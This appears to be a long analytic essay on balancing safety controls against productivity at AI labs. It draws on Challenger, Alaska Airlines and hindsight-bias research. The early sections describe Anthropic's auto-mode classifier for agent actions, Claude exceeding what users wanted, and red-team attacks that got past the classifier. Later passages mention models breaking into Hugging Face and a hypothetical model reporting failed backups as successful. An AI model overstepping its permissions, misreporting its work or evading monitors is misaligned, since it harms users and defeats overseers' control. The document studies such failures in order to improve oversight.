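A lab can save a lot of effort by matching each control to the risk of the work. Anthropic does this with auto mode, its replacement for the permission prompts. Claude can read and search files without a check, because reading changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the user's project, since the user can review and undo the edits later. A classifier checks riskier actions, such as running most commands or changing files elsewhere. OpenAI similarly reserves its strictest sandboxes for Astra and for work related to hacking.

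Like OpenAI's monitoring, the classifier works in stages, and its slower check runs only on actions that a fast filter has flagged. In Anthropic's tests, the fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%.

But the slower check also lets through some actions that the filter had rightly stopped. In Anthropic's small set of 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the share that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. Auto mode is still much safer than switching the prompts off, but it may be less safe than reading every prompt carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

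A better check can sometimes recover the lost protection without more interruptions. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode and showed Anthropic some of the attacks that worked. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Across all of Apollo's attacks, including a set Anthropic never saw, the share that got past the classifier fell from 12% to 7%.

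The same method could shorten the queue for approving experiments. In the earlier example, a reviewer who could handle eight requests a day and received seven and a half kept people waiting for two days on average. If an automatic check cleared two-thirds of the requests, the reviewer would receive two and a half a day and the average wait would fall to less than a fifth of a day. (This is somewhat optimistic, because the doubtful requests probably take longer to review.)

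In medicine, the evidence for remedies is weaker than the evidence for the problem. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) lists several proposals for reducing alert fatigue, including ranking alerts by severity and letting software suppress unhelpful ones. Each has proved workable only in single-site studies.

People also take fewer shortcuts when the secure option is the easy one. A sandbox protects Claude Code users well, but they have to configure it for each new tool, whereas switching off the permission prompts takes no effort. Anthropic has now made auto mode the default on most of its plans and stopped charging for the computing power its classifier uses. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a software engineer who had built his own version before auto mode existed, which sent only sensitive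 actions to a person. His colleagues hated the prompts, but his company considered skipping them too dangerous. He now uses auto mode for all his own code and goes back to manual review when the work affects other teams.

An AI lab could offer researchers a standard sandbox that starts in seconds and already contains the software they usually need. Researchers could use it unchanged without approval, but would need approval to connect it to the internet. Somebody has to keep the sandbox up to date, because researchers will start looking for a way around it once it lacks a package that half of them want.

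The simplest remedy for old controls is a review date. When a lab writes a rule, it can record what the rule is for and when someone must decide whether to keep it. The question of removal would then come up routinely, so the researcher in the deletion example would not have to raise it. The lab also needs rules for approving removals, since reviewers can remove a safeguard that still works.

In 2019, Logan Water, an Australian water utility, began a trial of five of its safety controls to decide what to do with them. According to Water Source's *Unlocking increased productivity, cost savings and work satisfaction through safety decluttering*, the trial led to a recommendation to abandon only one of them, the cards that told workers to stop and think before acting, because they wasted time and credibility. Permits to work also caused a lot of clutter, but the recommendation was to keep them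 and use them with caution. The trial also led to advice to remove generic material from induction sessions and the meetings before each job.

### Getting the most protection from a fixed budget

Even after a lab has made its controls less of a drag on its work, it still has to choose among them. Buck Shlegeris describes one way to think about this choice in Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (2026). A developer will give up only so much usefulness for safety. If it measures usefulness as the speed of its progress, it should choose the controls that reduce risk most for the delay it will accept.

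Suppose a lab will accept ten days' delay on each project and is considering three controls that do not overlap. All the figures are invented.

| Control | Delay per project | Serious incidents prevented per 1,000 projects | Prevented per day of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check on commands | 2 days | 8 | 4 |
| Isolated test environment | 7 days | 14 | 2 |
| Human approval of every experiment | 10 days | 10 | 1 |

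Human approval would use the whole budget and prevent 10 incidents. The other two controls together would take nine days and prevent 22, so the lab should choose them.

Shlegeris says a lab can get more safety if someone persuades the developer to sacrifice more for it, or invents techniques that provide more safety for the same sacrifice. With a budget of 19 days, the lab could use all three controls and prevent 32 incidents. Or it could find a way to send only doubtful experiments for human approval. Approval might then take one day and prevent 9 incidents instead of 10, so all three controls would fit into the original ten days and prevent 31.

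Ranking controls by the last column is a good start, but it can lead to a worse choice when the lab can't adopt part of a control. A lab that followed the ranking with eight days available would adopt the automatic check first and have too few days left for the isolated environment. Adopting the environment alone would prevent 14 incidents instead of 8.

Overlap matters more in practice. In the Claude Code experiment, human review caught 143 dangerous commands by itself, but the automatic check missed only 6 of those. Using both would have caught 943 of the 1,053 commands, compared with 937 for the automatic check alone. A lab should therefore judge a control by what it adds to the controls already in place. (Human reviewers might catch more if they saw only a few prompts a day, so 6 may be too low a figure for a well-designed combination.)

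Karnofsky similarly wants the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain". He argues that a very burdensome rule with a modest benefit can make the company less safe, because carrying it out takes up the safety staff's time. People who think a rule is unreasonable may also follow its letter and ignore its purpose. His example is Anthropic's security work, where the old policy led the company to put great effort into limiting outgoing data. He considers that a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected many small, dull improvements as a result. He had pushed for the policy to change, so he had an interest in finding fault with the old one.

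The model works only if the developer chooses controls for their effect on risk. Shlegeris thinks it fits a responsible company in a hurry, or a company that lets safety-minded staff choose the measures up to some limit on cost. It fits badly when the company wants to satisfy a regulator or an angry public, because the company will then prefer measures they can see and understand. After an incident, for example, the company may prefer a new approval form to a better classifier, even if the form prevents nothing.

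### Controls against rare disasters

A lab usually can't estimate how much a control does to prevent rare disasters, though all this assumes it can. Suppose a lab has a 1% chance of a catastrophic theft each year and a control halves it. Over thirty years, the lab would have about a 74% chance of seeing no theft without the control and an 86% chance with it. The lab would therefore learn very little about whether the control worked from thirty years without a theft. Meanwhile, everyone would see the delays it caused, and a manager looking for procedures to cut might well choose it.

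The research on clutter is open to this objection too. Raheemy and colleagues relied largely on the judgement of people in the industry, including an electrician who didn't believe that any of the paperwork helped. He knew how long it took, but was poorly placed to notice an accident it had prevented. Raheemy and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested most safety practices, so they did not try to decide which activities were worthwhile. They suggest first removing the waste from an activity, such as repeated questions or reports that no one reads, and then judging its value.

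A better reply is that a lab can test whether a control works without waiting for a disaster. The experiment with planted commands did this without running anything dangerous. It also allowed a fair comparison of two controls. If one stops 89% of the planted commands and the other 14%, the first is better however often real dangerous commands occur, provided that the real ones resemble the planted ones.

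That proviso is weakest for the disasters that matter most, because testers can plant only the attacks they think of. A lab can still test parts of its defences against these disasters. For example, it could ask an employee to try to copy a dummy file the size of a model's weights, and see whether the limit on outgoing data gave the security team time to respond. The test wouldn't show how likely a real theft is, so a lab choosing between tighter limits on data and a better check on its agents would still have to judge which danger is greater.

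## How a series of small changes weakens a safeguard

A lab learns very little about whether a control works from a few years without a disaster, but staff may still take those years as a sign that the control is stricter than necessary. If they loosen it slightly and nothing goes wrong, the looser version becomes the baseline for the next proposal. Researchers have studied this process mostly in spaceflight, aviation and shipping. Their best-known case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts.

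### Challenger's damaged seals

Morton Thiokol, a NASA contractor, built the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters in segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, one as the main seal and one as a backup. A similar pair sealed the joint at the nozzle. The designers expected a layer of putty to keep hot gas from ever touching the rings.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the problem to a test in 1977, four years before the first flight. Pressure inside the booster opened a joint slightly, although Thiokol had calculated that the joint would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Thiokol doubted that the opening would cause much trouble, and NASA kept the design.

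| Date | What engineers found | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had burned 0.053 inches off a main ring | Left it out of the review before the next flight |
| 1982 | The backup ring might not seal once the joint had opened | Reclassified the joint as having no backup, then waived the rule requiring one |
| February 1984 | Gas had damaged two main rings on one flight | Accepted further damage up to a calculated maximum |
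| January 1985 | Gas had got past main rings between segments on the coldest launch so far | Judged the risk acceptable |
| June 1985 | A main ring at the nozzle had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed | Imposed a launch constraint, then waived it before each flight |

In 1984, the calculated maximum loss from a ring was 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring had still sealed with 0.095 inches missing, so the margin was less than 6%. (A later test suggested that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal.) The designers had allowed for no damage, but NASA now had an official figure for how much damage was tolerable.

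One of NASA's safety checks made the damage more common. Technicians tested each joint for leaks by blowing air between the rings, and NASA raised the pressure so that the putty could not hide a bad seal. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty, and these holes directed jets of hot gas at the rings. At the nozzle, the share of flights with ring problems rose from 12% to 56% when the test pressure doubled, and to 88% when it doubled again. NASA and Thiokol knew the test could do this, but they wanted to be sure the main ring could seal.

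The 0.171-inch loss on an April 1985 flight was nearly twice the supposed maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, responded with a launch constraint, which required NASA to resolve the problem or justify flying with it before each launch. He then waived the constraint for six flights in a row because he thought a weak leak test had missed a ring that could never have sealed, and technicians were now testing every nozzle joint at the higher pressure. But a constraint does little to prevent a launch when the manager who imposes it also waives it before every flight.

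In December, Marshall asked Thiokol to help close problems that had long been open. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, proposed closing this one while his colleagues were still looking for a fix. When the Commission asked him why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before Challenger's launch, staff at Marshall mistakenly marked the problem as closed. Mulloy testified that he had waived the constraint for Challenger too, but there was no record of it. The constraint apparently covered only the nozzle anyway, and the joint that failed was between two segments.

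On the evening before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers argued for a delay because of the cold. NASA and Thiokol managers looked only at the temperatures of the flights with damaged rings and saw no pattern. All four earlier flights at 63°F or colder had damage in the joints between segments, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or warmer, and Challenger's joints were at about 31°F. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest earlier flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 300.

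### What 24 safe flights could show

The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last flight without losing a crew. If every flight carries the same independent risk *p*, the chance of 24 safe flights is (1 − *p*)²⁴. The highest risk that reasonably fits such a record, by the usual 95% standard, is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.12

So 24 successful flights out of 24 were compatible with a chance of losing a flight of up to about 12%, or one loss in every eight or nine flights.

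Feynman, a member of the Commission, reported in his appendix, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, that estimates of the risk of losing a shuttle on a flight ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. The flight record could barely distinguish between these figures. The chance of 24 safe flights was 79% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should still have given the engineers' figure a 44% chance after the 24 flights. NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to bring the upper bound on the risk down to 1 in 100,000. It eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, or about one per 68 flights.

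This calculation uses only the fact that the crews returned safely. The damaged rings were further evidence, but NASA's managers tended to mistake them for a sign of safety. They noted that the gas had burned through a third of a ring's radius, and that in a test a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep. They called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. An engineer would conclude that the bridge had failed to meet its design, rather than that it had a safety factor of three.

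Feynman found that NASA had relaxed its standards for the main engines in much the same way. At first, two sample engines each had to run without failure for twice the running time that NASA was certifying. Then turbine blades in a fuel pump began to crack. NASA limited the blades to 1,375 seconds, a running time at which inspectors had already found cracks, which removed the factor of two. It was then argued that a crack didn't count as a failure unless the blade broke. "With this definition no engine has yet failed," Feynman wrote. He accepted that cracks might grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them, but nobody had shown that cracks always grew that slowly.

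### Vaughan and the normalization of deviance

Feynman and the rest of the Commission thought NASA had accepted a growing risk because flights kept succeeding despite it. In *System Effects*, Vaughan tries to explain why capable engineers found this reasonable at the time.

The signs of danger were hard to interpret at the time. A flight with a damaged ring would be followed by one with little or no damage, and the engineers would conclude that their latest fix had worked. Some events, such as the record cold in January 1985, were so unusual that nobody expected them to happen again. Some damage became so common that it seemed to show the booster was working as predicted. Many parts of the shuttle had anomalies on every mission, so one more did not stand out.

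Each decision to fly also became a precedent. The engineers compared new damage with damage they had already accepted, and "within our experience base" became a reason to launch. Every flight with damage expanded that base, so a damaged ring that would have alarmed them in 1981 was unremarkable by 1985. New staff learned the accepted limit as if it were a property of the machine.

Vaughan adds two conditions that kept the process going. One is a "culture of production", in which keeping to the schedule had become part of doing the job well. NASA did stop flights for obvious threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not for an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. The other is "structural secrecy", in which the way an organisation divides its work keeps the people who are supposed to oversee a problem from seeing how serious it is, even if nobody conceals anything. In February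 1985, Thiokol warned about low temperatures in an 18-page briefing on the rings. The version that reached the most senior review was one page long and did not mention temperature.

This differs from the popular story in which managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Most of the decisions went through the proper reviews, and Vaughan's 1996 book on the launch concludes that no one broke any rules, according to Psych Safety's summary. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the Commission found that NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, which apparently never heard of this one. But one unreported constraint doesn't explain four years of openly documented damage.

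### Rasmussen's three boundaries

Vaughan says a lot about how people interpret danger but less about why the changes so often go in the same direction. Rasmussen, a Danish researcher who started out designing control systems for hazardous plants, offers a general explanation in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997).

Rasmussen pictures work as taking place inside a space with three boundaries, beyond which the organisation goes broke, staff have more work than they can bear, or the work is no longer safe. Managers push away from the financial boundary by asking for efficiency, and staff push away from the workload boundary by finding easier ways to do things. Both pushes tend to move the work towards the safety boundary. People constantly try small variations in how they work, which he compares to the random movements of molecules in a gas, and they are likely to keep those that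 save money or effort.

Having several safeguards can make it harder to notice that one is gradually weakening. If one lapses, the others usually prevent any harm, so nobody gets a warning. How much one team can safely relax its safeguard also depends on what other teams have changed.

For example, an AI lab might have a sandbox that fails to contain 10% of dangerous actions and a monitor that misses 10% of those that escape. Together they let through 1%. The sandbox team relaxes its settings until the sandbox fails 30% of the time, having calculated that the total will rise only to 3%. The monitoring team makes the same change for the same reason. If neither knows about the other, the total is now 9%, three times what either team thought it had agreed to. (This assumes that the two safeguards fail independently.)

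Rasmussen saw this pattern in the 1987 Zeebrugge disaster, in which a British ferry capsized. People responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passengers, timetable and harbour had each made choices that suited their own work, and none could easily see how the choices combined. He thought preventing the final mistake would only have postponed the accident until something else set it off.

Rasmussen's model is better at explaining why companies drift toward the boundary of safe operation than at predicting when a company might reach it. It doesn't provide a way to measure how close a company is, and it doesn't imply that every company will get there. Safety campaigns push companies back from the boundary, but according to Rasmussen they work only as long as someone keeps them up.

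### Practical drift in northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. An American radar plane was controlling both flights. Scott Snook, an army officer who studied organisations, called the main mechanism behind the shootdown "practical drift". His publisher, Princeton University Press, defines it as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

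Here the rule stays the same while people gradually stop following it. This may do no harm while each group works alone, because its habits suit its own job. It becomes dangerous when two groups have to work together and each assumes the other still follows the manual. For example, when the night-shift engineers approve one another's requests without reading them, a colleague who sees two names in the log may skip their own check, thinking somebody has already reviewed the request.

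### Dekker's drift into failure

Rules can also change as practice changes. Dekker's *Why we need new accident models* examines the crash of an Alaska Airlines jet off California in 2000. A large screw and nut adjusted the angle of the horizontal part of the tail. The thread needed regular grease, and when the thread wore away, the pilots could no longer control the plane.

When the manufacturer introduced the design in the 1960s, it recommended greasing the screw every 300 to 350 flight hours. Airlines, regulators and the manufacturer then extended the interval several times.

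| Year | Flight hours between greasings | Compared with the previous interval | Compared with 350 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 700 | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 1987 | 1,000 | 1.4 times | 2.9 times |
| 1991 | 1,200 | 1.2 times | 3.4 times |
| 1994 | 1,600 | 1.3 times | 4.6 times |
| 1996 | about 2,550 | 1.6 times | 7.3 times |

The last step replaced the limit on flight hours with a limit of eight months. Alaska Airlines also extended the time between measurements of thread wear from 2,500 hours to about 9,550. The regulator agreed to these changes, and Dekker stresses that nobody broke a rule by making them. Mechanics did not have to record the measurements, so the airline had no series of figures that might have shown the thread wearing down.

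He argues that people get better feedback on what such a decision saves than on the safety it gives up. An airline knows at once how much it saves by keeping a plane in service. It can't see how much safety it has given up, and each safe landing seems to confirm that it has given up none.

A lapse in maintenance contributed to the failure along with the long interval. Investigators found no sign that anyone had properly greased the screw at the last scheduled time, so it may have gone more than 5,000 hours without fresh grease. The lapse and the long interval made each other worse. Under the original schedule, if a mechanic had missed one greasing, the next mechanic could have corrected the mistake about 700 hours later.

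### Where the theories disagree

All four researchers think ordinary staff doing ordinary work can create the conditions for a disaster, but they differ on what changes beforehand. Snook describes practice drifting from the written rule, which an auditor could detect by comparing the two. That comparison would not reveal what happened at Alaska Airlines, because the airline had changed the rule itself. At NASA, the written requirement for a backup stayed in place, but waivers made it ineffective.

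They also disagree about remedies. Rasmussen doubted that a wider safety margin would help much, since people under pressure will probably use it up. He preferred to show staff where the boundary is and let them practise working near it. This could work well where engineers know the boundary, as with a crane's load limit. It would have helped NASA less, because when Challenger flew, Thiokol and Marshall were still arguing over how far the joint opened.

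The value of incident reports is also disputed. Dekker doubts that they prevent many accidents in industries that are already very safe, because people don't report what they regard as normal. Mechanics at Alaska Airlines greased the screw at night, sometimes in the rain, through an opening barely big enough for one hand. They did this every time, so it wasn't an incident. Before the Challenger accident, by contrast, engineers wrote many alarmed memos about the rings, but more reports would not have helped unless someone with the power to stop the flights had acted on them.

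Not every accident fits these theories, and any series of decisions can look like a gradual decline in safety to someone who knows it ended in a crash. Alaska's table of intervals is valuable partly because the airline recorded each interval before the accident.

### The arithmetic of a moving baseline

The greasing schedule shows how small steps add up when people compare each change only with the last one. If a safeguard goes through eight changes and each keeps 90% of the protection left by the one before, the protection that remains is

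0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

or 43% of the original. Each of the eight reviewers would have seen a loss of only 10%. If the lab had also refused any change that left less than 80% of the original protection, it would have accepted two changes (leaving 81%) and stopped the third (73%).

The 10% figure can be misleading. If a filter stops 99 out of 100 attacks, a change that keeps 90% of its protection leaves it stopping about 89, so the number that get through rises from one to about 11. After all eight changes, about 57 get through. For a very good safeguard, the first small loss causes the largest proportional rise in failures, and a reviewer who looks only at how many attacks the filter stops may not notice.

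Frequent changes don't have to weaken a safeguard. If four of the eight changes cut the protection by 10% and the other four raised it by 10%, the lab would keep 96% of it. The safeguard erodes when something pushes most of the changes toward less protection, as Rasmussen expected money and workload to do. A lab may also have good reason to give up protection against a danger that has gone away, but if it calculates the combined effect of its changes, it is less likely to give up protection without noticing.

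### Whether NASA's reforms lasted

After the Challenger disaster, NASA reviewed its list of critical parts, began recording anomalies so that staff could track them over time, and gave astronauts a say in the final decision to launch. On 1 February 2003, NASA lost another shuttle, Columbia, and the seven people aboard. A piece of insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank during launch and hit the wing.

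According to Vaughan, foam had damaged the heat-resistant tiles since the first flight in 1981. NASA had expected to replace some tiles after each mission and had budgeted for it, so staff treated the damage as maintenance from the beginning. Ray and others had objected to the O-ring design, but Vaughan found no comparable series of memos raising concerns about foam in the years before Columbia, presumably because nobody at NASA remembered a time when foam damage had counted as abnormal.

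NASA never fully carried out some of the reforms. The Commission had wanted a safety office with its own money and direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency. NASA created the office, but each of its centres kept a separate safety organisation that reported to the centre's director and got its money from the projects it checked. Other reforms took effect but later weakened. Congress and the White House raised NASA's funding after Challenger and later cut it, and NASA reduced its safety staff again. The International Space Station also gave the agency a new schedule to keep.

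Vaughan gives more weight to outside pressure than to the common explanation that organisations forget the lessons of an accident. NASA's leaders did not set their own budget, so they could restore the safety staff but not guarantee the money to keep them. She also thinks the Commission blamed individual managers too much, and that NASA therefore replaced people and procedures but left the pressure in place.

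Vaughan's evidence has two weaknesses. She worked for the board that investigated Columbia and wrote a comparison of the accidents for its report, so the board's agreement with her theory isn't independent confirmation. She also acknowledges that the reforms may have prevented accidents that nobody knows about. NASA flew 87 missions between the two losses, which, by the earlier calculation, is consistent with any risk up to about 3.4% per flight. That range is too wide to show whether the reforms made the shuttle safer.

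NASA's response to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia was rushed. It began designing a new safety centre before the accident investigation board had published its recommendations, then found that the centre was not the independent authority the board wanted. The board had also criticised NASA's culture for being too driven by deadlines. To change that culture, NASA gave bidders a few weeks to submit proposals and asked for data showing cultural change within six months.

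### Applying the theories to AI labs

Barkett and colleagues argue that the conditions that led to the Challenger disaster are present at AI labs. They compare the labs with NASA, Boeing, and the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which partly melted down in 1979. The plant's operators had grown used to handling small faults informally. Boeing, whose 737 MAX crashed in 2018 and again in 2019, gradually gave a piece of flight software more power to push the plane's nose down, while letting it depend on a single sensor, and approved each change separately.

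Barkett and colleagues pick out four mechanisms in these cases. The evidence that each is at work in AI labs varies a lot.

The claim that labs face production pressure is the easiest to accept. Labs compete for customers and staff, and governments treat AI as a matter of national power. Barkett and colleagues also say that the burden of proof has reversed, as it did at NASA, so that people who want caution must show that a model is dangerous. Three of the four works they cite for this date from 2018 or earlier, so those three can't describe how today's labs make decisions. There are also clear counterexamples. OpenAI restricted work on Astra, and Anthropic put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4, before anyone had proved that either model was dangerous.

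The calculation of shuttle risk applies most directly to false assurance from past success. Barkett and colleagues think that each model released without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next. If a lab had released 12 models safely and each had carried the same risk, the record would be consistent with a risk of up to 22% per release. In practice, the record shows even less about the next model, because new models are usually more capable than earlier ones. Nick Joseph's confidence in Claude 3 was better founded, because he could point to the record of GPT-4, a similar model. GPT-4's record would be weak evidence about a much more capable model.

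AI companies get faster feedback than NASA did. Customers may use a model millions of times a day, so a lab can learn about common failures within hours. It is harder to learn about rare failures, or whether a model behaves differently when it has more freedom or better tools.

Vaughan's term "structural secrecy" applies when an organisation's structure keeps the people in charge from learning how serious a problem is. Barkett and colleagues' evidence for it comes mainly from safety researchers who left labs and said that their employers put products first. Such accounts can reveal things that a company would never publish, but people who resign in protest are not a representative sample of staff, and a leader who rejects a researcher's advice may still have heard it. To show that structural secrecy occurs at a lab, someone would need to trace a particular warning through the company, as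 the Commission traced Thiokol's 18 pages.

The last mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety work on behalf of the American aviation regulator, whose managers sometimes overruled its engineers. AI labs likewise write most of their own safety policies, run many of their own tests and decide what the results mean. Outsiders struggle to check them because so much of the expertise is inside the companies. This is a serious weakness, but most of it has been there from the start, because AI companies have never had a strong regulator. In some places oversight is getting stronger, now that laws build on the labs' safety frameworks.

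Barkett and colleagues also cite the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, but one incident alone cannot show that staff had gradually come to accept a risk.

A more basic problem is how Barkett and colleagues chose their cases. They picked three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they concede that the cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 companies drift and six of those have a disaster, as does one of the 400 that don't drift. Investigators would find drift in six of the seven disasters, even though 99% of the drifting companies never had one. Drift would still be dangerous in this example, because it makes a disaster four times as likely (1% against 0.25%). But nobody could work that out from the seven investigations without knowing how many companies had drifted safely.

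A review of 33 studies found signs of normalization in every industry it covered, including oil, aviation and healthcare. This is not surprising, because the review looked at studies that applied that idea. The finding suggests that normalization is common, which could mean that many industries are in danger or that most normalization is harmless.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge other differences between AI and their cases. An engineer can measure how much of an O-ring has burned away, but there is often no agreed way to tell whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning or just a quirk. This could make drift at a lab harder to notice than it was at NASA. But AI companies also employ many people to work on safety, and some of them know the Challenger story well. Barkett and colleagues reply that knowing about a risk does not remove the pressures that produce it, though they admit that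 this is hard to verify.

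## Why a shortcut is often recognised only afterwards

Most of the people who accepted damaged seals at NASA, or longer gaps between greasings at Alaska Airlines, seem to have thought their decisions were sensible. Investigators judged those decisions more harshly after the accidents. The decisions may have been reasonable and look careless only because everyone now knows how they ended, or they may have been careless and the people making them had reasons not to notice. Psychologists have found evidence of both tendencies, and an AI lab that mistakes one for the other will either punish people for bad luck or excuse negligence.

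### What staff see when they approve a change

Before each release, staff at a hypothetical AI lab must read 500 logs of the new model's test runs to look for anything the automatic monitor missed. Each log records everything the model did on one task and takes about 15 minutes to read, so four people need about four days. The next release is a week away, and the four also have other tests to finish. Their manager proposes reading 100 logs instead, which would take less than a day.

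The manager has a decent argument, because at the last three releases the readers found nothing that the monitor had missed. Nobody objects to the proposal. The head of monitoring agrees with it, and so do two of the readers, who admit they stop concentrating after the first few dozen logs.

Everyone at the meeting can see that reading fewer logs saves three days. None of them knows how much it lowers the chance of catching misbehaviour, because that depends on how often the model misbehaves. If it misbehaves in one run out of 200, the readers have about a 92% chance of seeing at least one example in 500 logs (1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰), but only about 39% in 100 logs. If the model doesn't misbehave at all, the lab loses nothing by reading fewer.

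The agreement at the meeting is also weaker evidence than it feels. Everyone is relying on the same three releases, so four people's agreement gives the manager little more evidence than one person's opinion would. Someone with a vague doubt would have to argue for three more days of work without being able to say what the readers might find.

Three weeks after the release, a customer discovers that the model has been reporting failed backups as successful. An investigator searches the unread logs for the word "backup" and finds two examples within an hour. The decision to skip those logs now looks like an obvious shortcut. But the investigator knew what to search for, which someone reading the logs before the release would not have known.

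### How the outcome changes people's judgement

Hindsight bias is people's tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once they know it. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the classic experiments. Fischhoff gave students in Israel a short account of an event they were unlikely to know about, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, along with four possible outcomes. One group estimated how likely each outcome was. Four other groups read the same account with an extra sentence that presented a different outcome to each group as fact, so three of the four read something false.

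In one version of the Gurkha experiment, students who hadn't read an outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average and a Gurkha victory 21%. Students who had read that the British won gave a British victory 57%, and those who had read that the Gurkhas won gave a Gurkha victory 38%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across several events. Every time, the group that had read an outcome rated it more likely than the group that hadn't, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

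The extra sentence also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after some defeats. On a seven-point scale, students rated the relevance of this fact at 4.3 if they had not read an outcome and 5.8 if they thought the British had won. At the invented lab, people in the meeting might likewise have taken the readers' remark about losing concentration as small talk, while investigators might later have treated it as key evidence.

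Asking people to ignore the outcome barely helped. When Fischhoff told students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, they still rated it 9.2 points more likely than students who hadn't been told it did. In another study, people predicted what would happen on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, then tried to recall their predictions up to six months later. They remembered being more confident than they had been about the events they believed had happened. An employee who says after an incident that they always had doubts about a change may therefore be sincerely misremembering.

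Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, counted more than 800 papers that discuss the effect. But attempts to replicate Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's replication page, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one success and two failures. In the successful replication, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), Chen and colleagues tested 890 participants and found a difference of 0.6 standard deviations, a moderate effect. The general tendency is much better supported than any particular estimate of its size.

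People judge a decision by its result even when they know exactly how risky the decision was. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor chose heart surgery for a man in pain. The operation could extend his life expectancy by five years, but 8% of patients died from it. The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the doctor had made the same choice with the same information.

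Baron and Hershey afterwards asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count when judging a decision. Seven said no, but those seven had rated decisions higher when they turned out well. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and found the same effect.

People also judge cautious decisions by their outcomes. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, a man chose a certain $200 over an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. A manager who insists on reading all 500 logs and finds nothing may look overcautious, although the logs were worth checking.

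Baron and Hershey point out that when outsiders don't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad outcome is reasonable evidence that the decision was bad. A lab can also learn about the risk from a bad outcome. Suppose staff thought a change was equally likely to carry a 1% or a 10% chance of an incident. After an incident, they should put the probability of the 10% figure at 91%, and they might well reverse the change. But they could not have had this evidence when they approved it.

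Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how people judge a decision about a safeguard. They played a half-hour recording to 76 Stanford students about whether a city should pay someone to operate a drawbridge in winter. The operator would cost $100,000 a year. Without one, ice or debris could get stuck under the bridge and cause a flood, which would do $1 million of damage. The precaution was therefore worth its cost only if the chance of a preventable flood was more than 10% a year. (American courts often describe negligence in these terms.)

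The evidence was hard to interpret. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, but never as high as the new bridge. A retired dock inspector thought that boats had broken loose four or five times in 40 years, but couldn't recall the occasions.

| What the students heard | What they had to decide | Sided with the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| A planning hearing, before any flood | Should the city hire an operator? | 6 of 25 (24%) |
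| A trial, after a flood | Was the city liable for not hiring one? | 15 of 26 (58%) |
| The same trial, with a warning from the judge about hindsight | Was the city liable for not hiring one? | 14 of 25 (56%) |

Most students at the trials condemned a decision that three-quarters of those at the hearing would have made. The judge warned them to consider how events might have turned out differently, but this made almost no difference. Kamin and Rachlinski note that in the studies where this technique had worked, participants had to state or list their reasons.

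People may also be more inclined to assign blame at a trial than at a planning meeting. More importantly, the experiment can't show which group was right. Kamin and Rachlinski accept that people may underestimate dangers that have not yet happened, which they call a possible "foresight bias". If so, some of the students at the trials avoided a mistake that the students at the hearing made.

### When people have a reason not to notice

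A lab can't dismiss criticism just by calling it hindsight. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June 2026, before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI later wrote that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, but that doesn't settle whether the staff should have known better at the time.

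Motivated reasoning can hide a mistake from the people making it. Kunda (1990) concluded in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* that people are more likely to believe what they want to believe, but only if they can construct a justification that seems reasonable. A team that is fooling itself will therefore have a plausible reason for changing a safety procedure, just as a careful team will, so a good argument at the meeting does little to show whether the team is fooling itself.

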